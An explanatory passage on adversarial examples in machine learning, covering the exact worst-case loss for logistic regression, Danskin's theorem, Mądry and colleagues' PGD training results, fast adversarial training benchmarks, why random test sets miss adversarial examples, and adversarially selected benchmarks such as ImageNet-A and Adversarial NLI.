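After the adversarial step, the model is right for every permitted change to this input, but after the clean step some permitted changes still make it wrong. About half of the difference arises because the model's error is larger on the adversarial input, which makes the update larger. The rest comes from the direction of the update. The clean step mostly increases the first weight, which lets a perturbation change the output more, while the adversarial step mostly shrinks the second weight.

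Suppose the program keeps training on (0.2, 0.5) without attacking again. After five steps in total, the second weight has changed from negative to positive and is +0.137. The attacker should now lower the second value, so the worst input is (0.2, −0.1). The model's score is 0.56 on the old adversarial input but 0.48 on the new one. A program that never repeated the attack would overestimate the model's robustness from this point on.

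### The exact loss for logistic regression

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which grows as the margin shrinks, so the attacker wants the smallest margin.

A change δ adds y·w₁δ₁ + y·w₂δ₂ + … to the margin. Each term depends on one input value only, so the attacker can minimise the terms one by one. With δᵢ limited to ±ε, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ), which makes the term equal to −ε|wᵢ|. Together the terms subtract ε‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is exactly

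ln(1 + e^(−( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ )))

In the example, ‖w‖₁ = 3, so the attack subtracts 0.9 from 0.8. Other limits on δ replace ‖w‖₁ with other norms of the weights. If the attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of at most ε, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves the general result.

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed in 2014 differs from this one. In the same notation, it is

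ln(1 + e^( y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) ))

The printed formula matches the correct one when y = +1. When y = −1, it has the wrong sign on ε‖w‖₁, so the attack appears to help the model. With the same weights, an input with label −1 and a score of −0.8 has a clean loss of 0.371 and a worst-case loss of 0.744. The printed formula gives 0.168, which can't be the maximum because it is below the clean loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trace the error to a missing label in the gradient. The original paper's general formula for FGSM does include the label, so the error may not have affected its experiments.

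Under the corrected loss, an adversarial training step of size 1 changes the weights by p·y·x − p·ε·sign(w). The first term is an ordinary training step on the clean input, except that p is computed from the attacked input. The second term pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, as weight decay with an L1 penalty does, but that amount is p·ε instead of a fixed coefficient. It is 0.157 in the example and only 0.002 at a worst-case score of 5.

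Whether the pull fades depends on the data. Higher confidence alone isn't enough. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the clean score from 0.8 to 8, but it also raises ε‖w‖₁ from 0.9 to 9, so the worst-case score falls to −1. The pull can fade only on inputs whose margin divided by ‖w‖₁ exceeds ε, since this ratio is the largest change per input value that the model withstands. The ratio was 0.267 before the adversarial step and 0.318 after it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies this loss over a whole dataset and uses a related quantity, the margin that remains once the dataset includes every permitted perturbation of every input.

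Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty adversarial training places on the weights isn't guaranteed to fade, and that adversarial training makes underfitting worse. Galloway and colleagues tested logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25 and found that the penalty persisted. Their trained model still misclassified about 29% of the attacked test images, so many images were within ε of the decision boundary.

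Three of Galloway and colleagues' models can be compared fairly because they had about the same clean error of 4%. Under FGSM, which is the exact worst case here, accuracy was 71% after adversarial training, 57% with L1 weight decay and 36% with L2 weight decay. An ordinary model had a clean error of 1.6% and an accuracy of 1% under attack. Adversarial training was therefore the best of the three defences against the attack it targets. The researchers still prefer weight decay, partly because the adversarially trained model did worse when an attacker could set a few pixels to full brightness.

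### Danskin's theorem

No formula gives the worst-case loss of a deep network, so the program has to use the gradient at whatever input the attack returns. This gradient seems incomplete, because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters, yet the program computes its update as if the perturbation were fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on FGSM examples can't account for how the attacker will react.

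Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, explains why the program can often ignore the attacker's reaction to a change in the parameters. If exactly one perturbation gives the maximum loss, and the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, then the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. Near a smooth maximum, a small change in the perturbation barely changes the loss, so the attacker gains almost nothing by adjusting to a tiny change in the parameters. In the two-input example, the attacker doesn't adjust at all until a weight changes sign.

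Neural networks meet these conditions only approximately. Many have units such as ReLUs, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, but they argue that the update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. In their experiments, the adversarial loss fell steadily.

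The remaining condition is that the worst perturbation must be unique. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproving Mądry and colleagues' claim that any one of several equally bad perturbations would do. The two-input model with weights (2, 0) is a counterexample. The second value has no effect on the score, so every second value from −0.1 to 0.5 is equally bad, and the worst-case score is 0.4. If the attack returns (0.2, 0.5), a training step of size 1 moves the weights to (2.080, 0.201). The worst-case score then drops to 0.396, making the model slightly less robust.

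In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises if the parameters move along the gradient, and wrongly concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. Cevher's counterexample is the function |θ|, which rises in both directions from θ = 0.

In practice this seems to matter little. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several bad perturbations to find a direction that does lower the worst-case loss, and on CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster early in training. But they also report that plain PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, and that current theory can't explain why.

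A weak attack is a more practical worry. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the attack stops far below the maximum, the resulting gradient can push the update in the wrong direction, and that people commonly stop it early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and justifies the method by its results against the type of perturbation used in training.

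Even perfect attacks would not guarantee that adversarial training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a version in which the attacker and a linear classifier take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even though a stable and robust solution exists. The proof doesn't directly apply to ordinary adversarial training, which takes much smaller steps.

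### What Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017

The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks on test images. In all but the last row, the attacker had full access to the network's parameters (a white-box attack).

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
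| PGD images made for a separately trained copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps and kept the best of 20 random starts, and the one on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps. Without adversarial training, the MNIST network got only 6.4% of images right under the weaker FGSM attack, and the CIFAR-10 network got 3.5% right under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on both datasets, although the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. On MNIST, accuracy fell each time the attack used more steps or more starts, so 89.3% is best read as an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

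Network size affected how well PGD training worked. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with only two filters in its first layer, and kept doubling its size. Ordinary training could produce an accurate classifier at small sizes, but under PGD training the small networks learned to give the same answer for every image. The team expl
ains that a boundary has to bend much more to avoid a whole box around each image than to separate the images. As the networks grew, the adversarial training loss fell. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

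When the team attacked the MNIST network with a larger ε than it had trained on, accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. The network's first layer may explain this. Only 3 of its 32 filters were active, and each ignored pixels below some brightness. These filters completely block small changes to a dark background, but a larger change can cross the threshold at many pixels at once. When the researchers built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable on MNIST, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

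### What a low training loss guarantees

With the cross-entropy loss, if the true maximum loss on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.693, no permitted change can fool the model on that image, because the correct label always has a probability above one half. In the two-input example, the adversarial step lowers the worst-case loss from 0.744 to 0.667, so the model becomes safe on that input. Similarly, if the true worst-case loss averages 0.07 over a set of images, at most about 10% of them can have an adversarial example within S.

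However, training records the loss from an attack that may not find the maximum loss. In one extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. The guarantee also covers only the images whose loss has been measured.

Error under attack can be much higher on new images than on training images. In an example from Cevher's lecture, a network trained on ten-step PGD examples reached 45.9% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images at its best point during training, but only 39.5% at the end. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting. It is another reason to use the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

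A subtler problem is that attackers want wrong answers, but PGD searches for high cross-entropy loss. In Cevher's example, one perturbation of a picture of a dog leads the network to give 49% to "dog" and 51% to "cat", which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another leads it to give 26% to "dog" and at most 25% to anything else, so the answer is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attack that maximises the loss will end up with the second perturbation, even though it causes no error.

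*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) connects this mismatch with the weaknesses of adversarial training, including robust overfitting. Cevher presents an alternative in which the attacker tries each wrong label in turn and raises its score relative to the correct label's, while the network still trains on cross-entropy. With ten attack steps during training, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack peaked at 45.2% and ended at 45.0%. The peak was no higher than with PGD training, but the later decline almost disappeared.

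### Computing cost and cheaper variants

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with seven attack steps per update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with forty takes about forty-one times as much. Much research since 2019 has tried to get similar robustness from one attack step per update.

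In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The times in the table are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Training time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 6,954 s | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
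| PGD training with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Free-AT | 1,979 s | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |

Free-AT repeats each batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the model's parameters. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise than ε allows and takes one step. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains that N-FGSM doesn't clip the result. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, and LIET removes label information to keep training stable.

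The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters, and they take well under half the time. LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is only 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. Weight averaging added six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and took about 1% more time, so a comparison with plain PGD training would make the one-step methods look better than they are.

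Reducing training time can require more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.5 GB for PGD training. GradAlign, which penalises the network when gradients at neighbouring points differ, took 35,944 seconds on the same dataset, longer than PGD training.

A model can also suddenly lose nearly all its robustness partway through one-step training. This probably explains why one method, ELLE, averaged 32% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. *SORA* (2026) adjusts the step size during training to try to prevent these collapses, and proposes a measure that gives early warning of them.

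## Why do ordinary test sets contain no adversarial examples?

Developers want a test set to resemble the inputs a model will receive in use, so they draw it at random from the same source as those inputs. A random draw almost never produces an adversarial example, even when nearly every test image has one close to it.

### What a test score estimates

We can describe the inputs a model receives in use with a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible input and its label. The model's true error rate is the probability that it gets the next input wrong. Nobody can compute this directly, so developers estimate it by drawing some inputs from the distribution, keeping them out of training and counting the model's mistakes on them. If the true error rate is 1%, a test set of 10,000 images will give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2% about 95% of the time.

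The true error rate is an average that weights each input by how often it occurs. An input that turns up once in a billion draws barely affects it, and a test set of 10,000 images has only one chance in 100,000 of containing that input. The average is the right measure for someone who runs a machine that reads postcodes, as long as nobody tampers with the envelopes.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both kinds of failure with one object, the error set E, which contains every input that the model gets wrong. For a random input x,

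test error = probability that x lies in E

adversarial error = probability that some point of E lies within ε of x

A randomly drawn input can be very unlikely to be an adversarial example and still be very likely to have one nearby. In the same way, roads may cover 1% of a country and still pass within a kilometre of almost every house.

For example, suppose each input to a classifier has one prominent value v, either +1 or −1, that determines the correct label. It also has 784 faint background values that are unrelated to the label and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier adds v to 0.154 times the sum of the background values and uses the sign of the total as its answer. It should ignore the background, but ordinary testing barely reveals this flaw, because the background contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.154 × √784 × 0.1 = 0.43, which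 reverses the sign for only 1% of inputs.

An attacker who may change each value by 0.02 can shift the total by 2.43. The prominent value hardly moves, so the correct label stays the same, but the model now classifies fewer than one input in 2,000 correctly. Adding or subtracting 0.02 at random for each value instead raises the error only from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

### The low-probability explanation

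Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could fail on images that look just like the ones it gets right. They suggested that adversarial examples have an extremely low probability, so a test set rarely or never contains one. They also suggested that these examples are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so there is one near virtually every test image. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a real number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational.

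The evidence in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" comes from comparing optimised changes with random noise on MNIST. The size of a change is its root-mean-square value per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Optimised changes averaging 0.058 caused 100% error in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, as did changes averaging 0.065 in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was larger but caused 0% error in both networks. At 0.3, the noise caused 5.0% error in the first network and 4.3% in the second.

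The 0% is for training images, on which both networks made no errors even without noise, so it is less impressive than it looks. The paper also reports results on test images for three similar networks, each trained on half of the training set. Noise of 0.1 raised their error only from 2.0–2.1% to 2.6–2.8%, whereas optimised changes of about 0.06 again caused 100% error.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, wrote down a classifier that fits the analogy literally. It has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn real numbers, yet every one of those numbers has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule,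 or how the scattered pockets of error would form.

The literal version can't be right for a neural network. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so an image that it classifies correctly by a clear margin is surrounded by a small region of images that it also classifies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues offered the idea only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

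Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to a tilted boundary between classes rather than to pockets. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. The boundary has to cross this thin part in the right place, but it also extends outside it, where there are no data to constrain it. If the boundary is tilted so that it runs close alongside the data, a small step off the thin part crosses the boundary, even when the boundary is perfectly flat.

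The classifier with the faint background has a tilted boundary of this kind. If the background values varied by only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the classifier would make practically no errors on ordinary inputs, but changing each value by 0.02 would still shift the total by 2.43. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's result that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without affecting performance.

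A classifier can also score well on a test set and have no adversarial examples at all. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. It learned to ignore the left half and made no errors on new images. Changing its answer required turning the whole right half grey, or further toward the opposite colour, which anyone would see.

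### How rare are they?

Whether adversarial examples are rare depends on how the images are changed. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, made one million new digits with InfiMNIST, which applies small affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and slants) and noise to MNIST images. They tested three differently trained copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, on these digits and found that 2.199% (± 0.132) were adversarial. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, since MNIST networks typically misclassify about 1% of unaltered digits.

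The proportion, 2.2%, is far from "extremely low probability". In natural use, an ordinary test on slightly shifted digits would reveal an error rate that high. Rozsa and colleagues call it very small because they wanted adversarial examples for training and would have had to test about 45 images to find each one. An attacker who can try variants on the system would also need about 45 attempts on average if all digits were equally vulnerable. But the harmful variants probably cluster on badly written digits, so a clearly written one may take many more.

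Pixel noise seems to be a better case for rarity, but Ford and colleagues argue that even there, adversarial examples are what one should expect from a model's ordinary errors. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary and gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise has standard deviation σ at each pixel. The straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

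d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area below it. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest mistake is 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. If an image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest mistake.

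Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% error and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives the rough scale of the distance but can be far off for a single image.

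Part of the argument for noisy images follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a model misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds for every classifier, and a flat boundary makes the distance as large as possible for a given μ. The inequality doesn't cover the clean image itself, so the evidence there comes from measured distances.

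The formula also explains why adversarial examples can look so improbable. With the boundary at a distance of 0.23, 1% of noisy copies fall on the wrong side at σ = 0.1, fewer than two in a million at σ = 0.05, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ at σ = 0.02. Szegedy and colleagues were right that faint random noise practically never produces these inputs. But on Ford and colleagues' account, the inputs are the near edge of a large region of errors that stronger noise regularly reaches, so isolated pockets aren't needed to explain their rarity.

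This argument starts from the error rate on noisy images, and the same conclusion does not follow from a 1% error rate on clean ones. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound that connects a model's ordinary error rate to the average distance to the nearest mistake, but only for a simple synthetic dataset.

When no attacker is involved, the practical lesson is to measure errors under noise and other realistic disturbances, which takes only random sampling. For malicious use, Ford and colleagues conclude that a model with errors on noisy images is already insecure. A model that scores well on noisy images can still be insecure too. According to the formula, cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to under two in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest mistake, from 0.23 to 0.47. A test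 on 10,000 noisy images would then almost certainly show no errors, but an attacker would need to move an image by only 0.47 to cause one.

The link between the two kinds of robustness is also weaker outside random noise. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 55.3% of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested networks on a broader set of disturbances, including blur, rotation and colour changes, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Ford and colleagues' theory is about Gaussian noise.

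### Why not mix adversarial examples into the test set?

Adding adversarial examples to an ordinary test set would produce a score that depends on their share of the set. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), a classifier's accuracy falls to a little under 50% on a mixture of half real and half adversarial images. That figure mostly reflects the half-and-half mixture. A network that gets nearly all real images right and nearly all adversarial ones wrong would score about 90% if adversarial images made up a tenth of the set.

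The proportion of adversarial examples in a test set can also decide which model scores higher. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Robey and colleagues, ordinary training gave 94.38% accuracy on unaltered images and 1.25% under PGD, while training on PGD examples gave 84.38% and 47.07%. The ordinary model therefore scores higher, by 85.1% to 80.6%, if a tenth of the test images are adversarial, but lower, by 47.8% to 65.7%, if half of them are. The order changes at about 18%, and a developer cannot determine from the images which side of 18% to choose.

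A second problem with a shared collection of adversarial examples is that each example has to be made for a particular model. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images for each of their MNIST networks and fed them to all the others. The table gives the error of four of the networks, again on training images.

| Images made for | Linear classifier | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder network |
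|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 100-unit network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder network | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Nobody (noise of 0.1) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The 100-unit network classifies none of the images made for it correctly, while the 200-unit network gets 93.4% of them right. The order reverses on the images made for the 200-unit network. Neither result shows which network is more robust, since each one fails completely on the images made for it.

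Szegedy and colleagues emphasized instead that many of the images fool other networks far more often than noise does. They searched for the smallest change that would fool the first network, so each image lies just across that network's decision boundary and may not cross another's. When they enlarged the changes on test images from about 0.06 to 0.1, images made for one network fooled another with the same training data 98% of the time, and a third, trained on an entirely separate set of digit images, 43% of the time. Adversarial examples therefore often transfer between networks, but too unevenly for a fair comparison.

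### Test sets that developers select against a model

Some benchmarks are deliberately not drawn at random. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs in 200 of the ImageNet categories. The photographs are unaltered, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, and "adversarially selected" would be a better name.

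The team downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and 80 went into the benchmark.

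DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet images from the same categories, and the team estimates human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The filter had discarded nine in ten dragonfly pictures before anyone chose the final ones, so the 2% is not the network's accuracy on online photographs in general. The result does show that different networks share weaknesses, which is the main defence of the benchmark.

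*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for language, but people search for the examples. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers were given a passage and a target label and asked to write a statement that a model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other people checked the successful statements, and the test sets contain only the errors they confirmed. In one example, the passage reports that a rugby crowd chanted the name of a goose that had run onto the field, and the statement says that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

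In the first round, the writers tried to fool the language model BERT, so BERT scores 0% on that test set. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same training data for the task, scores 47.6%. On conventional test sets, RoBERTa's lead is much smaller, about one point on SNLI and four on MNLI. In rounds two and three, the writers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa, and the order reverses. When both models have trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scores 28.9% in round two and 28.8% in round three, while RoBERTa scores 25.4% and 22.1%. All four scores are below the 33% that guessing would give, so their size is less informative than the reversed order.

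Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain why this is a problem for rankings in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* A new model can top such a benchmark by making fewer errors than the model used for selection, or just by making different ones. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 90%. Most of the second model's mistakes are missing from this test set because the first model answered those questions correctly, so the filter removed them.

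Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering removes whole skills from the test if the model used for filtering has already mastered them. A later model could lose one of these skills without its score changing.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how adversarial filtering affects model rankings, using 18 language models and four datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the questions that these classifiers could answer reliably. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. Apart from the weakest models, which were already near the bottom of the ranking, almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose.

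Stronger filters made the questions harder for nearly every model, as intended. On MNLI, where most of the models normally score between 80% and 90%, the strongest filter reduced every model's score to roughly 35% to 45%, not far above guessing. The ranking then depended on small differences and changed with the choice of filter. On two datasets of commonsense questions, where the filter was less extreme, stronger models still tended to score higher.

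The filters also disproportionately selected questions on which human annotators had disagreed. This is partly because selecting a model's errors also selects mislabelled questions. Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and a model answers 95% of questions correctly. Among 1,000 questions, about 50 count as errors because the model is wrong and about 10 because the label is wrong. Keeping only the errors raises the share of bad labels from 1% to about 17%. Adversarial NLI and ImageNet-A use human checks to remove such cases. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether their low-agreement questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

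They still consider adversarial selection a workable way to build harder benchmarks. They advise testing many models and not judging a benchmark's difficulty by the score of the model used to select its questions. Filtering with several models at once might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would take more computation and would not resolve disputed labels. Readers of any newer benchmark whose makers discard questions that current models can answer also need to know which models were used for filtering, and should treat those models' scores separately.

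Bowman and Dahl would rather keep randomly drawn test sets and improve them with more careful labels and with harder questions or many more of them. They suggest supplementing these tests with competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures of each system. Because each system gets its own search, none gains an advantage just by differing from the one model used to choose the test examples.

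### Reporting the two scores separately

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually attack each test image separately for every model and report robust accuracy beside clean accuracy. Both figures use the same randomly drawn images, so robust accuracy is still an average over likely inputs. Nie and colleagues similarly report scores on SNLI and MNLI beside those on their own test sets.

Some papers combine the two figures. Laugros and colleagues divide accuracy on perturbed images by accuracy on clean ones. Their ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 83% and a score of 0.81 under Gaussian noise, so it classifies about 67% of noisy images correctly. A much worse network, with 50% on clean images and 49% on noisy ones, would score 0.98. The ratio is useful for studying how much a perturbation changes a model's performance, but it can't replace the two accuracies.

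A company can estimate its own error rate from both numbers and the share of inputs it expects attackers to send. That share may be close to zero for a machine that sorts parcels and very high for a spam filter. It can also rise after deployment, because attackers send more of whatever gets through.

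## What does a misclassified adversarial example show about a model?

A network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then labels an almost identical copy "gibbon". The copy still shows a panda, so the small change altered the network's answer without altering the correct one. The network's answer therefore depends at least partly on something other than what makes the picture a panda.

This inference is sound, but it doesn't identify what the network relies on or how many ordinary errors that reliance causes. A failed attack also doesn't show that the weakness is absent, because the search may have been poor or the model's gradients may have given it no useful direction (gradient masking).

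The inference holds only if the correct answer stays the same after the change and the model ought to withstand that change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny perturbations meet the second condition because the data has limited precision. An 8-bit image discards differences in brightness smaller than about 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them if the classes are well separated. For larger changes, the second condition depends on how the model is used. A 7 turned on its side is still a 7, but misreading it matters little if the scanner only ever receives upright digits.

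### When the correct answer changes too

Researchers rarely check the first condition image by image. They choose a limit ε and assume that no change within it affects the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

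| Largest change per pixel | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, which is large enough to turn at least a fifth of the digits into a different digit. A model that keeps its answer under every permitted change is wrong on these images, but the usual measure of robust accuracy counts it as right, and counts a model that correctly follows the change as fooled.

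Tramèr and colleagues call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration changes the label people give it but not the model's label. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the model's label changes. The idea of invariance-based examples comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), in which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues altered the class-specific content of MNIST and ImageNet images without changing a network's hidden activations. They could do this for almost any image.

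One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, its answer is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images from their program, the model's answers matched the original labels for 96% of images but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the handmade images, its answers matched people's labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and on many of these images the answer should have changed.

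Adversarial training made this problem worse. Among the images whose label had changed at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% and a PGD-trained network on none. The sample is small, but agreement with people also fell across a series of networks trained with increasing ε.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest this happens because MNIST is too uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in this dataset and remains one after changes of 0.4, though it would be a poor clue in handwriting generally. Data augmentation can make such clues less reliable. Networks agreed with people more often when they were trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well as pixel attacks, although those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

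The usual limits for photographs are much smaller, so the first condition is more plausible there, but it can still fail. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 are enough to turn one CIFAR-10 class into another.

### Good scores without the concept

If both conditions hold, we still need to judge how serious the model's reliance on something else is. Goodfellow and colleagues took a severe view in 2014. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of false building fronts. Such classifiers work on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that almost never appear in it.

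"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the flaw is not limited to deep networks. A simple softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final conversion of scores to probabilities, had an error of 99.9% on FGSM versions of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The paper attributes this confidence to linear units, which respond to every input that lies far enough in one direction, however unfamiliar it is. A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with low confidence. The same narrow response makes RBF networks generalise poorly.

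The Potemkin comparison is persuasive about unfamiliar inputs, where a good test score doesn't assure good performance. It is less clear as a description of what the model has learned in place of the concept, because a false front has nothing behind it, whereas later experiments suggest that many adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes.

### Patterns that people don't see

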